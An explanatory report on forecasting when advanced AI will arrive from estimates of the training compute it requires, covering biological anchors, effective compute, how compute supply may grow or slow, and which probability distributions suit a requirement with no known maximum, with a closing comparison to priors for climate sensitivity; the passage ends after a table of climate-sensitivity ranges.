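# Forecasting AI when the compute it requires has no known upper limit

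## What does it mean to be uncertain about the compute AI will require?

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Since about 2020, much of the field has done this by estimating how much computation it would take to train a system that capable. Forecasters know roughly how much computation developers have used so far and can project how much developers will be able to afford, but they do not know how much would be enough. Their estimates of that amount differ by many powers of ten, and nobody has established a maximum.

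### Training compute and its unit

Developers train today's leading AI systems rather than writing out instructions for them. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that are random at first, and feed it examples. After each example, a fixed procedure adjusts the numbers so that the network does a little better on similar ones. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this as trial and error on a huge scale. The compute required depends on the size of the network, since a bigger one needs more arithmetic per example, and on the task, since some tasks take far longer to attempt than others.

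Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. If the chips never sit idle, the total after 100 days is about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI called the run behind its GPT-6 Astra model its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors on which developers train AI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Calculating the training compute from that chip count would also require the speed of the chips and the length of the run.

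Because the totals are so large, forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^23 and 10^26 are three apart. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. That is the level at which *Large-Scale AI Models* begins, a list kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with public databases of training runs. GPT-2, a year older, took about a hundredth of that compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with training GPT-2 a million times. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, according to the institute's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest run on its list in 2026 is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 5,000 times GPT-3. Larger runs may well exist, because many developers publish too little for anyone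 to estimate their compute.

Training compute figures conventionally cover only the final training run, not the experiments done during development, which can also use a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller.

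### Why forecasters chose compute

Forecasters focus on compute partly because it has a standard unit, FLOP, while data and algorithms, which also drive progress, do not. The more important reason is historical. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) made the compute-based method well known. In a 2022 summary of that report, Epoch AI points out that many of the techniques behind modern AI were decades old before they worked well, and that they began to work when researchers could afford more computation. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and the resulting model's performance. If more compute predictably gives more ability, it makes sense to ask how much compute a given ability would take.

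Compute is only a proxy for capability. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's biggest model when it came out in early 2025, but many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Karnofsky worries more generally that a developer who could pay for all the compute would still need researchers, experiments and a way to give the system a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. Providing those attempts may be the hard part for a task like original scientific research. A forecast based on compute assumes that developers can overcome these other obstacles by the time they can pay for the training run.

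### The exact question

"How much compute will advanced AI require?" has no single answer as it stands, because two things in it can move.

One source of uncertainty is which kind of AI is being forecast. Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Other forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The two could arrive at different times. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and left users to decide whether the model meets that description. If he is right, AGI requires no more compute than OpenAI used for Astra. Transformative AI could still require more, because it is defined by its effect on the world.

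The compute requirement also depends on the state of the algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so the requirement falls from year to year. Cotra therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. She considered only one route, a single very large training run. That route is inefficient, and developers may find one that needs less compute, so Epoch AI treats a forecast based on it as a soft upper bound on the arrival date.

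Nobody trains models with 2020 algorithms any more, so a compute requirement based on them can't be compared directly with the FLOP used in current training runs. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is the FLOP used in a run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. If algorithms have become 100 times more efficient since 2020, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 10^29 effective FLOP.

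The efficiency multiplier is also uncertain. In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024), Epoch AI's director said that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had been falling about threefold a year. From 2020 to 2025 that compounds to a factor of about 240, which would put Grok 4 at 1.2 × 10^29 effective FLOP. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would double only every two to three years. Doubling every two and a half years gives a factor of 4 over the same period, which would put Grok 4 at 2 × 10^27 effective FLOP, lower by a factor of 60.

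Once the target and the year are fixed, the compute required is a definite but unknown quantity, like the amount of oil under an unexplored field. A requirement distribution describes this uncertainty by giving, for each amount of compute, the probability that it would be enough. This probability never falls as the amount grows, because a developer with more compute could still do the smaller run. The median is the amount at which the probability reaches 50 per cent, and the 90th percentile is the amount at which it reaches 90 per cent.

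### Why the estimates lie so far apart

No one has yet measured a requirement of this kind in advance, so forecasters look for something comparable. They usually choose the human brain, the only physical system known to have acquired general intelligence. But the brain's "training" could mean at least two things. One is the computation in a single brain between birth and adulthood, which after Cotra's adjustments leads to a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Another is all the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, which leads to a median of about 10^41. The full range is wider than the thirteen orders of magnitude between these medians, because each has its own spread and Cotra reserved a further 10 per cent probability for every biological comparison being too low. Better neuroscience would sharpen the figure for a single brain, but it would not show which of the two processes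 AI training resembles.

Estimates between these extremes are based on a network about as big as a brain, or some ten times bigger, and on how much experience it would need. Cotra named the effective horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in the report. This is roughly how much experience a system must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. It might be a second for recognising a cat in a photograph and years for running a research project. Cotra allowed anything from one second to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), counted at the pace at which a person takes in information. The compute needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon length, so this range alone adds nine orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

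The dispute is hard to settle because, on Karnofsky's account, the compute required depends on whether a long task can be learned in short steps. Writing an essay takes a person hours, but a network that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole one by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. If scientific research can be broken into short steps in the same way, the low end of the range is plausible. If it can't, each attempt during training is very expensive. Karnofsky estimated that, at 2021 prices, training a network ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world.

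### Three things "unbounded" can mean

When people say that the compute requirement has no upper limit, they may be making any of three claims.

In the mildest form of this uncertainty, the distribution over the compute AI will require has an upper limit, but nobody knows what it is. Someone may be convinced that a finite amount must be enough, for instance because evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount, and still be unable to name a figure that is certainly high enough.

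A stronger claim is that the distribution's upper tail may shrink so slowly that its mean is infinite. The forecaster is still sure that some finite amount of compute would be enough, but gives very large amounts too much probability for the mean to be finite. An infinite mean describes the forecaster's beliefs and does not imply that AI is infinitely hard.

The strongest claim is that no amount of compute would be enough without a new idea. Karnofsky says this is the objection to Cotra's method that he hears most often. Its proponents argue that people reason in ways that trial-and-error training cannot reproduce, however big the network. Karnofsky thinks the objection may be right but would not bet on it. He doubts that there is a stable line between pattern recognition and "true understanding", and he thinks critics have not described the missing ingredient precisely enough to predict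 what AI will fail at. He also says the objection delays AI only if researchers cannot find the missing idea in the coming decades.

That last reply concerns when advanced AI will arrive. The compute required with 2020 algorithms could still be infinite, even if researchers found the missing idea in 2024. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its combined index of AI benchmarks has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. A new method changed what developers get for their compute, and they found it quickly. This also exposes a weakness in effective compute. Its efficiency multiplier compares old and new algorithms at a performance both can reach, so it is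 undefined for an ability that 2020 algorithms could not reach at any scale.

### Why the median survives when the mean does not

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI will require 10^27 FLOP, 10^28 FLOP, 10^29 FLOP, or some higher power of ten, with no upper limit. She gives 10^27 a 20 per cent chance. Each time a value turns out not to be enough, she gives the next one a 20 per cent chance. These numbers are illustrative.

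| Requirement (FLOP) | Probability | Probability that this much is enough | Contribution to the mean (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 20% | 20% | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 10^28 | 16% | 36% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 10^29 | 12.8% | 48.8% | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 10^30 | 10.2% | 59.0% | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 10^31 | 8.2% | 67.2% | 8.2 × 10^29 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10^37 | 2.1% | 91.4% | 2.1 × 10^35 |

The mean is the sum of the last column. Each step multiplies the requirement by 10 and its probability by 0.8, so each entry is eight times the one before and the sum grows without limit. The mean would be finite only if the probability fell by more than a factor of ten at each step. The median is still 10^30 and the 90th percentile 10^37, because these depend only on where the running total of probability passes 50 and 90 per cent, and larger requirements don't affect that.

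Imposing a ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends almost entirely on the ceiling, which nobody knows. If the forecaster decides that no more than 10^41 FLOP could ever be necessary, and moves the 4.4 per cent of probability above that value down to it, the mean becomes 4.5 × 10^39. With a ceiling of 10^45 it is 1.9 × 10^43, about 4,000 times larger. The median is 10^30 in both cases. Averaging the exponents instead of the values gives a steadier figure, which is 31 without a ceiling.

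If she also gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that no amount of compute is enough without a new idea, and scales her other probabilities down to total 90 per cent, the average exponent becomes infinite as well. The median is still 10^30, but the 80th percentile moves from 10^34 to 10^36. The 90th percentile no longer exists, because the cumulative probability approaches 90 per cent but never reaches it.

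## How does uncertainty about compute become a probability for each year?

To turn the requirement distribution into dates, a forecaster also has to project how much effective compute developers will be able to put into one training run in each coming year. The chance that the AI arrives by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below that year's compute. If the forecaster in the table above expects the largest run to reach 10^29 effective FLOP in 2028 and 10^30 in 2029, she gives the AI a 48.8 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 59 per cent chance by the end of 2029. Her probability for 2029 alone is the difference, 10.2 per cent.

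A forecaster will be unsure how fast compute will grow as well as how much AI requires. The usual approach is to have a computer randomly draw a requirement and a path of compute growth many thousands of times. The probability for each year is the share of draws in which the path has passed the requirement by then.

### What the supply of compute consists of

The effective compute of a training run is the product of the money spent on chips, the computing speed per dollar, the length of the run, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Their yearly growth factors therefore multiply, and their orders of magnitude add.

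| Component | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 2.6× | 0.42 |
| Speed per dollar | 1.35× | 0.13 |
| Length of run | 1.4× | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15× | 1.18 |

Epoch AI estimated the figures for speed, length and algorithms. The spending figure is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, divided by the growth in speed and length. The algorithmic figure is the least certain, with a 90 per cent interval from 2× to 6×, so effective compute may be growing 10-fold to 30-fold a year.

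Cotra's forecast worked the same way, using spending and price per FLOP but no separate term for the length of the run. In Epoch AI's summary, spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest country, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress also has a ceiling. Before any of these caps takes effect, her assumptions amount to growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Her forecast gave transformative AI a chance of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. That is roughly 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.6 a year over the next 50 years.

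Changing only the forecasts of compute supply can change the probability substantially. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model gives only about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the supply forecasts of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

### A worked example

Suppose the compute required is log-uniformly distributed between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, and developers can afford 10^26 FLOP today. The range spans fifteen orders of magnitude, so each has one fifteenth of the probability, or 6.7 per cent. Without both limits, the range would have no finite width to divide by. The probability that developers first reach the required compute in a given year is 6.7 per cent times the number of orders of magnitude by which affordable compute grows that year.

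If effective compute grows 10 times a year, it crosses one order of magnitude each year, and the chance of reaching the required amount is 6.7 per cent a year. If it grows 3 times a year, it crosses 0.48 of an order and the chance is 3.2 per cent. If it grows 1.3 times a year, it crosses 0.11 of an order and the chance is 0.8 per cent. Growth would be about 1.3 times a year if only the chips improved, while spending, run length and algorithms stayed the same.

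A narrower range would raise all three figures by the same factor. With an upper end of 10^36, they would be 10, 4.8 and 1.1 per cent.

Now let growth slow down in stages, with 10-fold growth for four years, threefold growth for five, and 1.3-fold growth from then on.

| Years | Growth a year | Chance in each year | Chance in each year, if AI has not yet arrived | Total by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
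| 1–4 | 10× | 6.7% | 6.7% rising to 8.3% | 26.7% |
| 5–9 | 3× | 3.2% | 4.3% rising to 5.2% | 42.6% |
| 10–29 | 1.3× | 0.8% | 1.3% rising to 1.8% | 57.8% |

The median arrival is in year 19. If growth had stayed at 10-fold, the median would have been in the middle of year 8. Some probability remains until year 85.

Between year 9 and year 10 the yearly chance falls by three quarters because compute grows more slowly, so developers get through the possible values more slowly. Nobody has learned anything new about AI, and the requirement is no less likely than before to lie in the next order of magnitude. The fourth column accounts for how each failure rules out some values and makes the remaining ones more likely. This raises the chance within each stage, but not nearly enough to offset the slower growth.

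The chance that AI arrives in a given year is the probability that the compute it requires falls within a given order of magnitude, multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude crossed that year. Many forecasts have a peak followed by a long tail because that number is high now and unlikely to stay high.

### How long fast growth can last

There is fairly good evidence that growth in compute can continue for a few more years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and found no compelling reason for the trends to break before 2030. If they hold, the largest models in 2030 would take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest when the report was written, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judged that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times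 the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while a run that size would be needed only if growth exceeded its present rate, which leads to 10,000 times. Both judgments depend on investors continuing to pay.

Some of today's growth, though, comes from one-time gains, such as longer training runs. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so past a certain length a developer would do better to wait and start with the newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

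Another such source is a bigger share of the world's chips. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed AI computing capacity, with runs growing 4 to 5 times a year and capacity 2.3 times. At those rates a single run would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years. Whole companies are also taking a bigger share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow no faster than the world's total, which is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI found that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold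 in 2023.

Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70 per cent a year, and their operating cash flow about 23 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, further increases have to come from savings, borrowing or new shares. All five companies are profitable and can do this for some time, but they can't increase spending by 70 per cent a year indefinitely. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay about level until 2030. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so if spending stayed level, annual purchases of compute would grow only 1.3-fold a year, though the installed total would grow faster for a while.

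The consensus could easily be too low, because companies' future spending depends on how much AI earns. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the yearly revenue of frontier AI at around $100 billion and notes that it has more than tripled each year for over four years. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion, enough to pay for almost any cluster anyone could build.

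**Chips.** Spending more money does not immediately produce more chips. Until recently the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones, so AI could grow by taking capacity from phones. It is unclear how much more AI can take. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, cites evidence that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production in 2025, but about 90 per cent of advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, both of which AI chips also need. 80,000 Hours puts AI's share of the most advanced production at around half by late 2026. The 12 per cent and one-half figures probably cover different sets of factories, but either way some part of the supply chain is close to the point where AI can grow only as fast as new factories open.

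New factories in turn need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. In a pessimistic case that 80,000 Hours describes, ASML's output would limit growth in world chip production to 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year.

On current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. All the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 totalled 1.9 gigawatts. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will take 4 per cent or more of US electricity by 2028 even if sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold increase would bring this to 40 per cent. Power will probably constrain developers less than chips will. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the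 normal price, and they can spread a training run over several sites.

Adding power, chips and buildings takes time. A company can rent a few thousand chips at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait between planning and use. Investors also want to see the return on one stage before they pay for the next. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits delay that to about 2035. This estimate is for a company's whole stock of chips. A single training run can keep growing faster for another year or two by using a larger share of that stock, so the estimate is consistent with the more optimistic *AI in 2030*.

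A larger training run helps little without more data to learn from, and human-written text is running short. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, projects that natural text will run out around 2029. As a partial substitute, developers have a model attempt many problems with checkable answers and train the next model on the successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and programming, but less well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. The essay also raises the possibility that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already had from ordinary text. The mathematical results of 2026 make that less plausible for mathematics, but leave the question open for business strategy and running a laboratory.

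### When compute slows, algorithms may slow too

The example treats effective compute as one quantity. A forecaster who projects its components separately has reason to lower the assumed threefold yearly improvement in algorithms if chip growth slows. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute for experiments and for training grow together, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

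Suppose compute growth falls from fivefold a year to 1.5-fold, as in the ASML case. In orders of magnitude, growth slows from 0.70 a year to 0.18, a quarter of the old speed. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and the worked example would give a 4.4 per cent chance each year. If algorithmic progress also slowed to a quarter of its speed, effective compute would only double each year and the chance would be 2 per cent.

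Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take human experts. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the researchers found that agents would reach month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029. They tested the model by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differ in compute but hardly at all in algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with some flattening at the top. They did not consider evidence from two model families decisive.

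The forecast dates have not held up well. The time horizon had been doubling every seven months, but according to 80,000 Hours it has doubled every four months since developers began training models to reason. A new training method caused that change, and the model does not account for new training methods. Algorithmic progress plausibly still tends to rise with compute, since experiments need chips, but it is doubtful that the two grow in strict proportion. The model also assumes that researchers, human or artificial, are never the bottleneck, so it cannot represent AI systems speeding up research by doing it themselves.

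### Soon or much later

This leads to a common argument that advanced AI will come either soon or much later. 80,000 Hours argues that progress depends on rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and that neither can keep its present rate much beyond 2030. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the supply of suitable people would run out if that continued. So by some time between 2028 and 2032, either AI has become good enough to pay for its own growth and do part of the research, or progress slows and the yearly chance of success drops substantially. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, it would take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's scaling of pretraining compute (the compute for the first and traditionally largest stage of training).

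The argument is right about the direction, but there are several reasons to think the two periods are less sharply divided than it implies.

The sources of growth end at different times. Run length may stop growing around 2027, the leading companies' share of world compute around 2030 and the supply of researchers in the early 2030s. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years. 80,000 Hours allows for this in its rough odds, which give 40 per cent to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to a slower path that gets there before 2036 and 30 per cent to everything else. If the first period ends with 2029, the probability falls from about 12 points a year until then to a still substantial 5 points a year from 2030 to 2035.

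Growth in compute also depends on how close AI is to the target. If AI can nearly do most office work, it will be earning trillions of dollars, and chipmakers and power companies will have strong reason to expand. If it is far off, revenue and investment will stall. A single projected path for compute misses this connection. Including it makes arrival in the early 2030s more likely, because growth would continue in the cases where only a little more compute is needed. It also lengthens the tail of the forecast, because growth would slow in the cases where much more is needed.

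Another objection is that AI may need a new idea as well as compute, as the critics Karnofsky answers believe. *AI in 2030* gives no date for general intelligence, partly because nobody knows whether these critics are right. If they are, and the rate of new ideas depends little on the size of the largest training run, the yearly chance of general intelligence will not fall when chip growth does. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances as basic as deep learning happen roughly once a decade. It argues in reply that more researchers with more compute find such ideas faster, which is probably true, though nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

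The peak in the worked example depends on the assumption that the compute requirement is log-uniform. Slowing from 10-fold to 1.3-fold growth a year cuts the orders of magnitude crossed each year by a factor of nearly nine. The yearly chance would hold steady only if each later order of magnitude carried about nine times as much probability, which few forecasters believe. A milder slowdown is easier to offset. Cotra gave her largest single weight, 30 per cent, to an anchor centred near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Starting from about 10^29 effective FLOP in 2025 and growing 12-fold a year, developers would get there around 2030, when many of these limits are expected to take effect. Under her weights, a slowdown would therefore push back the most likely years if it came in 2028 but not if it came in 2032.

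## What can a forecaster assume when no maximum is known?

The worked example above spread probability for the compute requirement evenly over fifteen orders of magnitude, from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP. Forecasters often defend an even spread as the right belief for someone who has no idea how large a quantity is. The argument for this is good, but it applies only when the range has no ends, and the probabilities in an even spread with no upper end cannot add up to 1.

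### Why each order of magnitude gets the same probability

A prior is the distribution a forecaster adopts before looking at the evidence, and an ignorance prior is one meant to favour no value over another. The obvious choice, treating every number of FLOP as equally likely, strongly favours high orders of magnitude when the requirement could lie anywhere between 10^26 and 10^41. Nine tenths of the numbers in that range are above 10^40, so the forecaster would be 90 per cent sure that the requirement was within a factor of ten of the maximum, and would give a chance of 1 in 100,000 to anything below 10^36.

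The log-uniform distribution of the worked example avoids this. Its density at an amount of compute C is

p(C) = 1 / (C ln(b/a)), for C between a and b,

where a and b are the smallest and largest possible requirements and ln is the natural logarithm. Each order of magnitude is ten times as wide as the one before, and the C in the denominator makes the density ten times lower, so the two effects cancel and every order gets the same share. The median is √(ab), about 3 × 10^33 FLOP in the example. The mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a), about 3 × 10^39.

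The argument that this describes ignorance is about units. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), wanted to remove the arbitrariness from priors, and held that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Suppose one forecaster counts in FLOP and another in GPT-3 training runs of 10^23 FLOP each, and neither has any idea how large the requirement is. Switching units gives nobody new information, so both should use the same density function, f. If they are also to agree about any given amount of compute, then

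f(C) = f(C/k) / k

for every conversion factor k. Setting k equal to C gives f(C) = f(1)/C, so the density has to be proportional to 1/C.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys had a different rule that gives the same prior. It makes the prior at each value proportional to how sharply an observation could distinguish that value from its neighbours (formally, the square root of the Fisher information). If measurements have a constant percentage error, they distinguish 10 from 11 as well as they distinguish 10^30 from 1.1 × 10^30, so the rule gives 1/C, which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior for a scale.

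Neither argument determines a or b, the two ends of the range. A forecaster who can name both in FLOP already knows something about the scale, so the argument about units no longer fits her situation.

### What happens without an upper end

A density of 1/C gives every order of magnitude the same weight, ln 10 or about 2.3. With no upper limit there are infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the total weight is infinite and the density cannot be scaled to total 1. Statisticians call such a function an improper prior. The usual remedy is to pick a large upper limit b, but the answer then depends on the choice of b.

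| Ceiling (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 10^26 | Share of each | Chance that 10^36 is enough | Years to the median, at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 15 | 6.7% | 67% | 7.5 |
| 10^51 | 25 | 4% | 40% | 12.5 |
| 10^76 | 50 | 2% | 20% | 25 |
| 10^126 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 50 |

As the assumed maximum rises, the chance that any particular amount of compute will be enough falls towards zero. A forecaster who tries to assume nothing about the maximum therefore becomes certain that no amount anyone can name will be enough, without having learned anything about AI.

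Improper priors, whose probabilities don't add up to 1, do little harm in most fields because the data correct the problem. For example, a reading from a kitchen scale makes a weight of ten tonnes practically impossible, and the probabilities that remain add up to 1. AI forecasters have no comparable measurement. They know that the runs so far have not used enough compute, but they would expect that equally whether the requirement is ten times larger or 10^100 times larger. Each failure rules out only values at the bottom of the range.

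### Distributions that add up to 1

A forecaster can choose a ceiling for a reason, most often an estimate of the computation that evolution used, and assign a fixed probability to the requirement being above it. Cotra, for example, gave 10 per cent to all her anchors being too low. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, similarly gave an initial weight of 10 to 20 per cent to AGI being impossible. With 10 per cent above 10^41, each order of magnitude below it gets 6 per cent, and the chance that 10^36 is enough is 60 per cent. With 10 per cent above 10^51 instead, that chance is 36 per cent. Reserving some probability therefore allows for the ceiling being wrong, but the forecast depends on where the ceiling is almost as much as it would without this allowance.

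A power law needs no ceiling. The probability that the requirement exceeds x is

P(C > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m,

where m is the largest amount that has already failed and α is a positive number. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the remaining probability by 10^−α, so the chance per order of magnitude is always 1 − 10^−α. The first table in this report, with its steady 20 per cent, is a power law taken in steps, with α about 0.097.

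The mean of a power law with minimum m is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. Few forecasters would choose an α above 1, since it implies a better than 90 per cent chance that each tenfold increase in compute will be enough, given that less was not. A power law for AI will therefore nearly always have an infinite mean.

A power law assumes that the chance of success in the next order of magnitude of compute stays the same however many have failed, so after thirty failures the thirty-first is as promising as the first was. The forecaster also has to choose α, which sets that chance and matters about as much as the ceiling did. If the chance is 10 per cent per order of magnitude, ten more orders are enough with probability 65 per cent; if it is 20 per cent, the probability is 89 per cent. As α approaches zero, the density approaches 1/C and the forecast goes back to "never".

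In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice if the requirement is the product of many independent uncertain factors, because their logarithms add, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. The forecaster must supply a best guess and a typical error, and someone who knows nothing about the requirement has neither. All the distribution's moments are finite, but when the uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude, the mean is still too far above the median to be useful. With a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, the mean is 1.15 s² orders above the median, or about 29 orders if s is 5.

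The next table compares the three, with parameters chosen so that every median is about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. The log-normal is centred on 10^34 with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and excludes values below 10^26.

| Distribution | 10^30 is enough | 10^36 is enough | 10^41 is enough | 10^51 is enough | 10^41 is enough, if 10^40 was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform to 10^41, with 10% above | 24% | 60% | 90% | not stated | 38% |
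| Power law, 8% per order | 28% | 57% | 71% | 88% | 8% |
| Log-normal | 17% | 64% | 91% | over 99.9% | 30% |

The choice of distribution hardly matters near the middle. It matters more for the next few years, where the probability that four more orders of magnitude are enough ranges from 17 to 28 per cent, and it matters a great deal beyond 10^41. The clearest way for a forecaster to choose is to use the last column and ask what she would think if 10^40 effective FLOP had failed. If she would then expect success soon, she believes in something like a ceiling, and a log-uniform or log-normal distribution suits her. If she would be no more hopeful than she is today, a power law suits her. If she would be less hopeful, because so much failure suggested that the whole approach was wrong, she needs a tail heavier than any power law, such as that of the log-Cauchy distribution, in which the logarithm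 itself has a power-law tail.

### Ignorance about which variable?

Even when a quantity's minimum and maximum are fixed, spreading probability evenly over one description of it can spread probability very unevenly over another. Climate scientists have argued about this for two decades in the case of climate sensitivity, S, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. They can also describe S through the feedback, λ, the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree it warms. The two are linked by S = F/λ, where F, the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide, is about 3.7 watts per square metre. Someone who knows nothing about S also knows nothing about λ, but she cannot spread her probability evenly over both.

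Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, let both climate sensitivity (S) and the feedback parameter (λ) run from 0.37 to 10, so the two ranges describe the same climates. The chance that S is above 5 °C is 52 per cent if every value of S in that range is equally likely, but 4 per cent if every value of λ is equally likely.

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, drew attention to how much of the disagreement over the upper limit came from such choices. With a flat prior on S, their 5–95 per cent range reached 11.6 °C, which Frame and colleagues later corrected to 14.5 °C. James Annan's blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) credits the study with showing that descriptions of ignorance that seem natural can give very different results from the same evidence. Annan and Hargreaves (2011),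 in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, argued that nobody should use a flat prior on S, because the results depend strongly on the upper bound the researcher picks. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95 per cent limit was close to 4 °C.

Their 2020 paper reports what three kinds of evidence imply under three priors. The figures are 5–95 per cent ranges for S in °C.

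| Evidence | Flat on S | Flat on λ | Half-Cauchy on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| Variation from year to year | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

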